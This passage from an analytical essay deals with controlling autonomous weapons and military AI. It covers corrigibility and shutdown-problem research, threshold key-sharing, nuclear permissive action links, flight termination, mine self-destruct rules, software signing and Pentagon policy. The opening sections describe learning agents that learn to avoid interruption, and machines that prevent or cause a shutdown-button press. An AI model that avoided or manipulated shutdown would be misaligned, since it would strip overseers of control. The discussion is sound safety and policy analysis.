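Later papers reach different results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of problems in which the machine can also tamper with its own rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims a method that can modify any goal to meet the first three requirements and the fifth, with an extension that meets the fourth. The two results may be compatible because they start from different assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

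### Interruptions during learning

A machine that learns from experience might learn to avoid its operators. In Orseau and Armstrong's example from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it receives nothing for the trip. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. A weapon could similarly learn to avoid places where its commander tends to call it back.

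Orseau and Armstrong prove that some learning methods are not biased by interruptions in the long run. Q-learning, a standard method, is one of them because it rates each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever actually happens. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if an operator forced it, so interruptions do affect its ratings. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa use the action the machine would have chosen itself.

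The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited experience. The proofs also require the machine to ignore some interruptions early on, because constant interruption might prevent it from exploring. Under the schedule that Orseau and Armstrong use for their most general agent, the machine would ignore about 14% of interruptions after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million, which would be unacceptable in an armed drone. A designer could avoid this by training the machine in simulation and ending its learning before deployment, since the problem arises for machines that keep learning in use.

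Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can have this property and named policy search as a doubtful case. Developers now use methods from this family to train language models. The theorem also assumes that the operators have given the machine a correct reward function and that only the people its designers chose can interrupt it. It therefore does not address whether those people should have that power.

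### Machines with no preference about how long they run

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) examines how general the difficulty is by proving three theorems about machines that can prevent a button press, cause one, or leave the button alone. A machine that prefers what it expects to happen without a press will try to prevent one, and a machine with the opposite preference will try to cause one. The theorems rest on mild assumptions, mainly that the machine has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Thornley also finds that patience makes the problem worse, because a more patient machine will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

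*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that the theorem leaves out any request to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could change what a machine prefers, because the request is evidence that something is wrong and because the machine may care about respecting it. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but the reply depends on a machine that cares what people want, which again raises the question of whose wishes it should care about. In a war, the machine would also have to determine whether the request came from its commander or from an enemy.

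Thornley's own solution starts from the theorem. A machine that has no preference between a press and no press has no reason to interfere with the button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training machines to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such a machine tries to do well in however much time it has, but won't give anything up to get more time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on simple games and two small language models, using a reward that penalises repeatedly choosing courses of action of the same length.

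Thorstad objects that Thornley's training method can make a machine worse at its task. In one of his examples, a machine collecting coins can press a button that extends its game from two steps to five. A machine trained in Thornley's way chooses between the two lengths at random, however many more coins the longer game offers. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the machine treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain, so the method still does not make it corrigible. Enemy fire can also shorten a military drone's operation, just as a shutdown does, so a drone trained this way might have too little reason to avoid it unless its designers could train it to treat the two differently.

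### Dividing authority among key-holders

None of these scoring rules protects against a bad commander, but requiring several people to agree on an order might. This is the idea behind the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Suppose each possible key-holder is corrupt with probability 0.01 and, separately, unreachable with probability 0.05 when a lawful order is urgent. Suppose also that honest holders always refuse to misuse the weapon, while corrupt holders cooperate with one another but still carry out lawful orders. These numbers are invented and serve only to compare arrangements.

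With one holder, the risk of misuse is 1% and the risk of failing to act is 5%. If two holders must agree, misuse requires both to be corrupt, so its risk falls to 0.01² = 0.01%. But either one's absence blocks a lawful order, so the risk of failing to act rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

If any two of three holders are enough, the same formula gives both risks. The chance that at least two of three people have a problem that each has with probability *p* is:

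3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

When any two of three people can exercise shared authority, the probability that at least two would misuse it is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the probability that each person would do so independently. The first term covers exactly two people and the second covers all three. The same formula gives the probability that at least two fail to act, which would leave too few people to use the authority. If each person has a 1% chance of misusing it, the probability of misuse is about 0.03%. If each has a 5% chance of failing to act, the probability of failure is about 0.7%. Both probabilities are lower than with a single holder, and the same is true when three of five people must agree.

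| Holders needed to act | Risk of misuse | Risk of failing to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The 1% is the chance that a corrupt person holds the key, not the share of orders that are corrupt. If a corrupt person is the only holder, every order is at risk until somebody removes them.

A stop command calls for a different rule. If any one of three holders can stop the weapon, a stop fails only if all three are out of reach, which has a probability of 0.0125%. But the chance that at least one holder is corrupt and could stop a lawful operation is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. An army that fears runaway drones more than sabotage might require two keys to launch and one to stop. It might decide differently for a missile defence system, where a wrongful stop could kill as many people as a wrongful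 launch.

Shared authority could also make supervision in the off-switch game more reliable. If three supervisors are each wrong one third of the time and their errors are independent, their majority decision is wrong about 26% of the time. Waiting for that decision is worth about 4.9, compared with 4 for a single supervisor. The improvement would be smaller if all three judged the same blurred picture.

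### Threshold cryptography

Threshold cryptography lets a machine enforce such a rule without relying on one person to count the votes. Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. It hides a secret number in a line on a graph. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at that height. One holder receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two holders can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the secret. A holder with only one point learns nothing, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic to make this exactly true. To require three holders, the designer uses a parabola instead of a line.

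In the more useful versions, nobody assembles the whole key. Each holder uses their share to produce part of a digital signature on an order, and enough parts combine into a valid signature. The drone rejects any order without a valid signature. A thief who steals one share cannot launch anything, and losing one share does not disable the weapon if two others remain.

The mathematics guarantees only that enough shares took part, not that the holders understood the order or agreed to it freely, or that the drone then attacks the right target. The check is also only as secure as the software that performs it. If the supplier can remove the check through an update and is corrupt with probability 0.01, the risk of misuse under a two-of-three rule is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9997, or about 1.03%, slightly worse than with one holder and a trustworthy supplier. So updates would need several independent signatures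 too.

### Key-holders with the same employer

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the holders are independent. If all three work for one person who can make them sign, that employer effectively holds every key, and the risk of misuse goes back up to at least the employer's own 1%, however many signatures the rule requires. When Musk reportedly ordered coverage cut over Kherson, a lock that required several SpaceX engineers to sign would have stopped him only if enough of them had refused.

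Even a small chance that one person controls all three holders removes much of the benefit of sharing authority. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one person, corrupt with probability 0.01, controls all three, and a 90% chance that they are independent. The risk of misuse is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.03%, or about 0.13%, more than four times the 0.03% risk when they are certain to be independent. Similarly, if all three holders depend on one satellite network that is down 5% of the time, adding holders cannot bring the risk of failure below 5%.

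A better arrangement would draw the holders from bodies that no one person controls, such as the armed forces, the legislature and a court, and connect them through separate networks. This would slow decisions, and holders with little military knowledge might approve whatever the officer recommended.

The power to replace key holders can also defeat the scheme. Suppose a president can dismiss anyone who refuses, and each replacement has a one-in-three chance of complying. The president would need to try three people on average to find one who complies, and six to find two. The third official Nixon tried agreed to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. Giving key holders fixed terms, or having different bodies appoint them, would make replacing them much harder.

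## Codes, locks and shutdown devices in service

Dividing authority among several key-holders works only if the weapon will not operate for anyone without a key. The United States has built such weapons since the early 1960s, when it began fitting coded locks to its nuclear bombs. Engineers have also built devices that destroy a weapon in flight, confine it to an area or disable it after a set time. Most of these locks and devices protect against one or two of the five threats (machine fault, takeover by an outsider, and misuse by an operator, a supplier or the highest lawful authority), and none protects against all five.

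### Permissive action links

By the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them on aircraft with allied pilots. By one account, American inspectors found one of these aircraft armed and ready to take off, guarded by a single 18-year-old American sentry. The sentry told them he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

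In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs), coded locks inside the weapon, for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies as the people a PAL should keep out. Concern about allies was the original reason for the locks.

A 1961 proposal set out the basic design, in which a small decoder, buried where it would be hard to reach, would keep the arming circuits disconnected until it received the right code. Recent PALs take codes of 6 or 12 digits, and too many wrong entries permanently disable the weapon. That limit matters more than the length of the code. Without it, a machine trying one code a second would get through all the six-digit codes in under 12 days. If the weapon allowed ten tries, a thief's chance of guessing a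 six-digit code would be one in 100,000. A tamper-resistant skin is meant to stop a thief from bypassing the lock.

The designers wanted a nuclear weapon that would always work when properly ordered, and only then. These aims conflict, because a lock meant to prevent unauthorized use can fail, and a crew may not receive the code in time. The generals opposed the coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), partly for that reason and partly because they resented the idea that Washington did not trust them. They later accepted PALs because they could deploy locked weapons closer to the front without much fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

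American bombs rely on separate safety switches, not the PAL, to prevent accidental detonation. These switches stay open until they receive a signal that a fire or crash is extremely unlikely to produce. The signal pattern is unclassified because the switches are meant to guard against chance, not thieves. Each switch should fail in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents, so the risk that two independent switches both fail is below one in a million per accident. As with key-holders, this calculation doesn't hold if one event can defeat both.

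No unauthorised nuclear explosion has occurred, but this is weak evidence that the locks work, because few people are known to have tried to cause one. The installation record of permissive action links (PALs) is easier to judge. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974, when the two countries were close to war. In 1981, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

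Bellovin also repeats a well-known story that the launch code for US missiles was once 00000000. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, and the air force has since denied it. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin argues that Blair confused permissive action links (PALs) with "use control systems", which are separate devices. If the story is true, the air force installed the lock as instructed but left it open, because it cared more about making sure the missiles would always launch when ordered than about preventing an unauthorized launch.

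### The two-person rule and the president's sole authority

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Two trained people must be present, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. In a Minuteman missile's launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. Some early PALs split the code between two people, who each knew half. A submarine launch requires much of the crew.

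The Soviet Union relied more heavily on people. It declined a US offer of PAL technology in 1971, preferring, in a phrase Bellovin quotes, "people watching people who watched still other people". The army, the KGB and a political officer shared control of the weapons. Three rival organisations are probably more independent of one another than two officers from the same unit, although all three answered to the same party leadership.

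The lock and the second officer protect well against a thief or a rogue crew, but not against the person entitled to give the order. In the Congressional Research Service's account of an American launch order, the president may consult advisers, then picks an option from prepared war plans and proves his identity with codes on a card he carries. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

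Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. An officer can use the codes to confirm that an order came from the president, but not to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course.

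PALs may even have strengthened the president's sole authority. Before the locks, senior generals could in practice have launched their forces without permission. One general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later said he had worried that Power was unstable and had the means to launch without permission. Locks shifted that power from the generals towards the president. A democracy should want this if its main fear is a disobedient general, but the locks do not protect against a dangerous president.

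The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. Supporters argue that it allows a fast decision, since a Russian missile could arrive in about 30 minutes and some analysts think the president would have less than ten to decide. Critics accept this argument for a response to an attack but not for a first strike, when there may be time to consult Congress. Several bills before Congress would restrict first use or require notice of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* makes the same distinction. Past reforms addressed unauthorised launches, while today's proposals address an authorised but unwise first strike.

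The argument from speed is much weaker for the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. A missile defence battery has seconds to respond, but a president would not need to send armed robots into the capital within ten minutes to counter a missile attack. Requiring other people's consent for such a deployment would reduce readiness only slightly.

Drones are also harder to lock than nuclear bombs. Bellovin's general lesson from PALs is to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it". Every nuclear weapon needs a precise firing sequence, and very few people can rebuild one. A thief can replace a locked drone's computer and keep the motors and the explosive. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly ran on an unencrypted consumer computer. A coded lock on a cheap drone would stop a crew from misusing it on impulse, but it probably wouldn't stop an enemy with a workshop from using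 the drone.

### Flight termination on test ranges

A PAL works only before launch, so it cannot stop a weapon in flight. Test ranges use a flight termination system to stop a vehicle after launch. A safety officer, who normally does not answer to the team flying the vehicle, watches its track on a map. If the vehicle leaves its permitted corridor, the officer sends a coded radio command. A receiver on board then cuts the engine or sets off a charge that breaks the vehicle up. In newer systems, an onboard computer compares the vehicle's position with limits that people set before launch and ends the flight if the vehicle crosses them.

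The officer gives this stop command under unusually good conditions, with radar, a clear radio link, an empty area below and no stake in finishing the mission. US rules for commercial rockets require a design reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. Proving that by testing alone would take about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, so engineers rely on duplicate parts and on tests of each component. With two independent chains that each work 97% of the time, at least one would work 99.91% of the time.

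A machine may not stop quickly even after it receives a shutdown command. When SpaceX's Starship rocket lost control on its first full test flight, in April 2023, its termination charges fired, but the rocket took about another 40 seconds to break up. The delay hurt nobody because the rocket was over the sea.

The United States puts remote self-destruct systems on the nuclear missiles it test-launches, but not on those it keeps ready for war. If those had them too, an enemy who obtained the destruct command could destroy them in flight. Good codes would make that very unlikely, but the military has judged even a small chance too high for weapons meant to deter an attack. As a result, if a launch is ordered by mistake, nobody can cancel it once the missile is in flight.

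### Limits on place and time

A machine can also stop without a command when it leaves its permitted area or reaches its time limit. These limits contain the effects of a malfunction and restrict what a hurried operator can do by accident.

An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. Most drones take their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or imitate. A drone that receives false signals may calculate that it is inside its permitted area when it is over a town outside it. Cameras that match the ground to stored images are harder to fool, but they can fail over water or snow.

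A timer depends only on a clock, so it is harder to attack. It also limits where the weapon can do damage. A drone flying at 60 km/h with ten minutes left cannot strike anything more than 10 km away. The timer does nothing to prevent a wrong attack within that radius, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

The supplier that sets a drone's area limits can also remove them. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, used to block its drones from flying near sensitive American sites. In January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. The change showed that one company could redraw the boundaries for a whole fleet. An area limit therefore offers little protection against the supplier, and it does not stop a commander from attacking people inside the permitted area.

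### What a weapon does when it loses contact

Designers can make a weapon respond to a lost communications link in several ways, ranging from shutting down, which lets an enemy disable it by jamming, to continuing its mission, which leaves its commander unable to recall it.

| Behaviour after a lost link | What an enemy gains by jamming | What the commander gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lands or shuts down | Removes the weapon and may capture it | The mission |
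| Returns to base | Ends that flight | The mission, and perhaps the secrecy of the base |
| Keeps flying but holds fire | A delay | Time and fuel |
| Attacks only a target approved earlier | Very little | The chance to cancel |
| Keeps searching and attacks what it finds | Very little | All control until contact returns |

Returning to base safely requires working software and an accurate position. The Fire Scout helicopter that flew on towards Washington had a faulty return program. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged American RQ-170 spy drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had cut the drone's control link and sent it false position signals, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the cause remains unsettled. Even a drone that shuts down can cause trouble, as the navy's idle drone boats did off California.

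Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that a correct attack is worth 10, a wrong one costs 200, and the commander would want to cancel a fraction *p* of attacks. Once contact is lost, stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth:

10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 10 − 210*p*

Carrying on is better if *p* is below 10/210, or 1 in 21. The civilians who might die in a wrong attack have no say in how an army scores that harm, and an army that scored it at only 50 would carry on until *p* reached 1 in 6.

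Suppose *p* is 2% and the enemy jams nine flights in ten. A drone that stops when jammed is then worth an average of 0.98 per flight, and one that carries on is worth 6.2. The enemy would also have less reason to jam drones that carried on. This is a strong military argument for carrying on, and it is why a promise to build weapons that always stop would be hard to keep in a war like Ukraine's.

A permission that expires would be a compromise. The commander's station could send the drone a signed message every minute that allowed attacks for the next 20 minutes. An enemy would then have to jam the signal for 20 minutes to stop the drone from attacking. But a commander who noticed a mistake during jamming might have to wait almost 20 minutes for the permission to expire. The length of the permission affects both risks, so the army could choose a short one near a city and a longer one over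 open sea.

### A numerical standard for mines

For more than a century, international law has dealt with weapons that outlast their owner's control. A 1907 treaty required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets a more precise standard for land mines and, unusually for a treaty, states how often a shutdown device may fail.

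The standard covers anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each mine must have a device that destroys it automatically and a back-up that disables it when a component such as a battery runs out for good. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With both devices, at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

For 10,000 mines, that allows up to 1,000 that have not self-destructed after 30 days and up to 10 that still work after 120. If the self-destruct device only just meets its limit, the back-up must not fail in more than 1% of the remaining mines. A battery that runs down is a good back-up because it needs no signal or decision, and an enemy can't jam it. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, though, and somebody has to clear it.

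The rule also applies to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. It is weaker for other scattered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, which need these devices only "to the extent feasible". Governments could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. Belarus cited that clause in a 2004 declaration, which is listed in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

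Amended Protocol II sets a standard for how a mine is designed and built, but doesn't prescribe a test. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works, testers would have to check about 3,000 mines and find none still working. The flight termination standard requires the same number of tests. Results in war may also be worse than on a test range. After the 1991 Gulf War, a contractor clearing one part of Kuwait reported well over a thousand American scatterable mines that had failed to destroy themselves, far more than the Pentagon's stated failure rate implied.

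A small drone would easily meet a similar limit, because its battery lasts less than an hour. The limit would matter more for a ground robot that waits for weeks, or a sea drone that lies dormant on the seabed until a ship passes. Such limits do not restrain a commander during the permitted time, and a scattered mine is still just as deadly to the wrong person on day 29.

### Passwords, permissions and the signing key

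Software has four common kinds of protection. An identity check establishes who is using a system, for example with a password and a card. Permissions determine what that person may see or do. Logs record what they did. Signed updates ensure that new software comes from an approved source.

Signing uses two mathematically linked keys. The supplier keeps one secret and uses it to compute a signature from the update's exact contents. Every drone holds the other, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If an enemy changes one character of the update, the check fails and the drone does not install it.

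Identity checks, permissions and logs are software, so an update can replace them. Whoever holds the key used to sign updates can create a user with full permissions, switch off the logs, or make a drone ignore a stop command, unless separate hardware prevents it.

A valid signature shows who approved an update but doesn't guarantee what the update does. In 2020 hackers inserted malicious code into the software of SolarWinds, an American company, before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers, including US government departments, installed the compromised software, even though their computers checked the signature correctly.

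An army can require two signatures on each software update, one from the supplier and one of its own after testing. This protects against a disloyal supplier and a hacker who steals one key. It also delays urgent repairs, and the army's signature adds protection only if the army understands the code well enough to judge the update. The requirement does not restrain a head of government who can order the army's technicians to sign.

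### The army's memo on NGC2

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) shows how far a real system can fall short of these basics. It links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, so orders to fire pass through it, but it is not an autonomous weapon. Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies under a $100 million contract.

*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes an army memo that rated the prototype "very high risk". Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the army's chief information officer, signed it on September 5, 2025. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and no log recorded what they did.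 The army also could not verify that the software was secure, and it had not assessed some of the outside companies' applications. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Chiulli feared that an enemy could get in and stay without anyone noticing. An insider would have found this even easier. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also described a rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight".

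Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, a narrower claim, since many of the flaws were in other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo had helped the army rank and reduce the risks. None of them disputed the memo's main findings about the system as it was at the time. Weak security is normal in an early prototype, but this one had already passed orders to howitzers firing live shells.

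Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes a complaint that staff should have raised the issues in discussion instead of writing a memo. Although discussion may well be faster, the public learned that the logs were missing only because somebody put it in writing. Without a document, Congress would have had nothing to check the army's later assurances against.

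The army reported progress a year later. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes an exercise in the Mojave Desert with more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Officials said every application now undergoes code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the system. In one recent test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for a break-in. Soldiers had also been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, the kind of control people find ways round, and commanders made the suppliers change the log-in.

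This account comes from the army and does not establish that the logs and permissions now work. Automatic isolation also raises again the choice between stopping a system and letting it run. The monitor could isolate a healthy application by mistake, or because an enemy has learned how to make it look suspicious. Troops could then lose the application that directs artillery when they need it. Some soldiers at the exercise kept whiteboard maps as a back-up, mainly because they were still learning to use the tablets.

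The army has also made itself more dependent on one supplier. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), the army had been testing rival versions from Anduril and Lockheed Martin in two divisions. It then chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and assigned Lockheed to help install Anduril's product. A single data layer is easier to secure and inspect than two, but it also matters more who signs its updates.

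### The F-35 "kill switch"

In early 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The supposed kill switch would be a supplier cut-off, where the suppliers are the American government and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Canada and Portugal were reconsidering the jet because of tension with Washington, but according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch*, neither had mentioned such a device.

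The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said on March 18, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Switzerland's defence department had already said that nobody could remotely control or block its jets, and that it needed no consent to use them to defend itself. Lockheed Martin pointed to the Swiss statement and a similar one from Belgium. All of these parties were selling or buying the jet, and outsiders cannot inspect its code. Still, TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a switch, and a government that built one would risk its whole export trade if a customer discovered it.

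The customers do depend on the United States for parts and software. Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* explains that crews load a package of data before each mission, including the location of enemy air defences. The packages pass through a network that also manages spare parts and software updates, and the United States controls both the packages and the updates. Without them a jet could still take off, but its information on threats would become increasingly out of date, and a lack of parts would gradually ground it.

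This kind of cut-off is slow, so a customer would have time to appeal, buy parts elsewhere or finish a short war. An ally whose deliveries slowed down also could not easily tell punishment from an ordinary shortage. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions only 44% of the time in 2025, down from 67% in 2021, partly because parts were scarce. *Pentagon can’t track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon struggles to account for its own F-35 parts.

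Governments can use a company's product in the same way. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a personal newsletter, quotes Musk as saying that the US military, and ultimately the president, are responsible for the speed limits on Starshield terminals. If Musk is right, Ukraine was constrained by another government's decision as well as a company's.

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning change its software without the maker's permission. He did not explain how, and there is no sign that anyone has done it. Thubron doubts the claim in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*. The jet reportedly has more than eight million lines of code, independent researchers cannot get one to study, and a country that succeeded would probably receive no more upgrades.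 Israel took a safer course. Before buying the jet, it negotiated the right to add its own electronics and do much of its own maintenance.

If Tuinman were right, the news would be both good and bad for the Netherlands. The same check keeps both the jet's owner and its enemies out, so a method that let Dutch engineers install unapproved software could also help an enemy who learned of it.

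## What military rules and international law require

American nuclear weapons in Europe got coded locks only after President Kennedy ordered them. The nearest equivalent to that order for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines them. It requires ways to stop a weapon, though not in every situation, and puts almost no limit on who may have the power to use or stop one.

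### Stopping a weapon under Directive 3000.09

The directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that people must be able to exercise over a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities from 2012, including this one. Some vagueness is reasonable, because people have less time for judgment when using a gun that shoots down incoming rockets than when using a drone that hunts tanks, but vagueness also makes the rule hard to break. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

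The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to break off an attack or consult its operator if it cannot keep to the intended time and area. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching off the weapon's functions. But the directive does not require a stop command that works throughout an attack. Only weapons classed as "operator-supervised" must let an operator end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the directive also permits unsupervised weapons. A drone with no antenna to receive commands could probably comply by staying inside its search area and ending its search when its time ran out.

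Weapons must also have tamper protection and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties" could do by interfering with them. This covers a thief or a hacker, but not a supplier with permission to update the software or a president who orders an attack. The directive also makes access to the software more important, because the armed forces must show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must test any change to confirm that critical safety features still work, which would help expose a bad update.

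Much of the chain of command falls outside the directive. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon, so it may not apply to an AI model in a data centre that chooses an area and ranks the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, the police or the border agencies. A president who wanted to use drones to disperse protesters could therefore assign them to another agency.

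### Who approves a new weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check that commanders can exercise judgement over the weapon, that it resists tampering, and that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.

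These three officials all answer to the defence secretary and the president. They approve types of weapons, not orders to use them, so their review doesn't limit how many drones one person may command or where that person may send them.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, not people
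- supervised weapons that defend drones in the same way
- devices that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

The Patriot missile system caused two of the best-documented accidents, but it would probably be exempt from the review whether its crew approved each launch or only supervised. The testing rules would still apply to it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The rule on human judgement would still apply to that weapon, but the reviewing officials would not check whether the weapon follows it.

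Compliance also depends on staff. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditors, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The directive requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon enters service. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts.

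### Did the January 2026 memorandum remove human judgement?

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a Pentagon AI memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The public text of that memorandum, issued by the Department of War (2026) on January 9 and signed by Hegseth, does not support the claim. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement, and it repeals no weapons policy by name. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would make little sense if the Pentagon had already dropped its central rule.

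The memorandum weakens the directive's position. It requires the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum's instructions, which are mostly about speed. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the directive is a department policy, not a statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive the rule on human judgement, because the directive has its own, narrower waiver procedure. A classified annex could contain further provisions.

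Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants new AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. That deadline weakens a protection Judge Lin relied on in the Anthropic case, the Pentagon's ability to test each new model before installing it. Testers with a month would probably still catch obvious refusals, but they would be much less likely to find a hidden trigger.

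### Trump's order against supplier cut-offs

The June order places more limits on suppliers than Directive 3000.09 does. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US personnel depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the order, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

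The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, but the wording is less definite. It clearly covers a company that switches off a deployed model. It less clearly covers a published exclusion that the Pentagon accepted when it signed the contract, because the Pentagon never had the excluded use to lose. A model trained to refuse certain requests falls somewhere between these cases.

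The order also allows agencies to meet this requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can make a cut-off expensive for the supplier, but the supplier's engineers could still carry it out. The order protects AI systems, so it probably would not cover a satellite network carrying video from piloted drones, the kind of service that SpaceX reportedly cut over Kherson.

The order defines the chain of command as working towards "a lawful objective" and forbids unlawful surveillance, but it does not restrain the president and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Its protection against suppliers therefore strengthens the government's control of military AI but does not make it harder for the government to misuse the technology.

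The 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed in early September. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, Adevărul's Romanian summary of a Washington Post report, reports that officials were still revising the directive later that month. No new version appears to have come out since, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

### Congress and the proposed drone command

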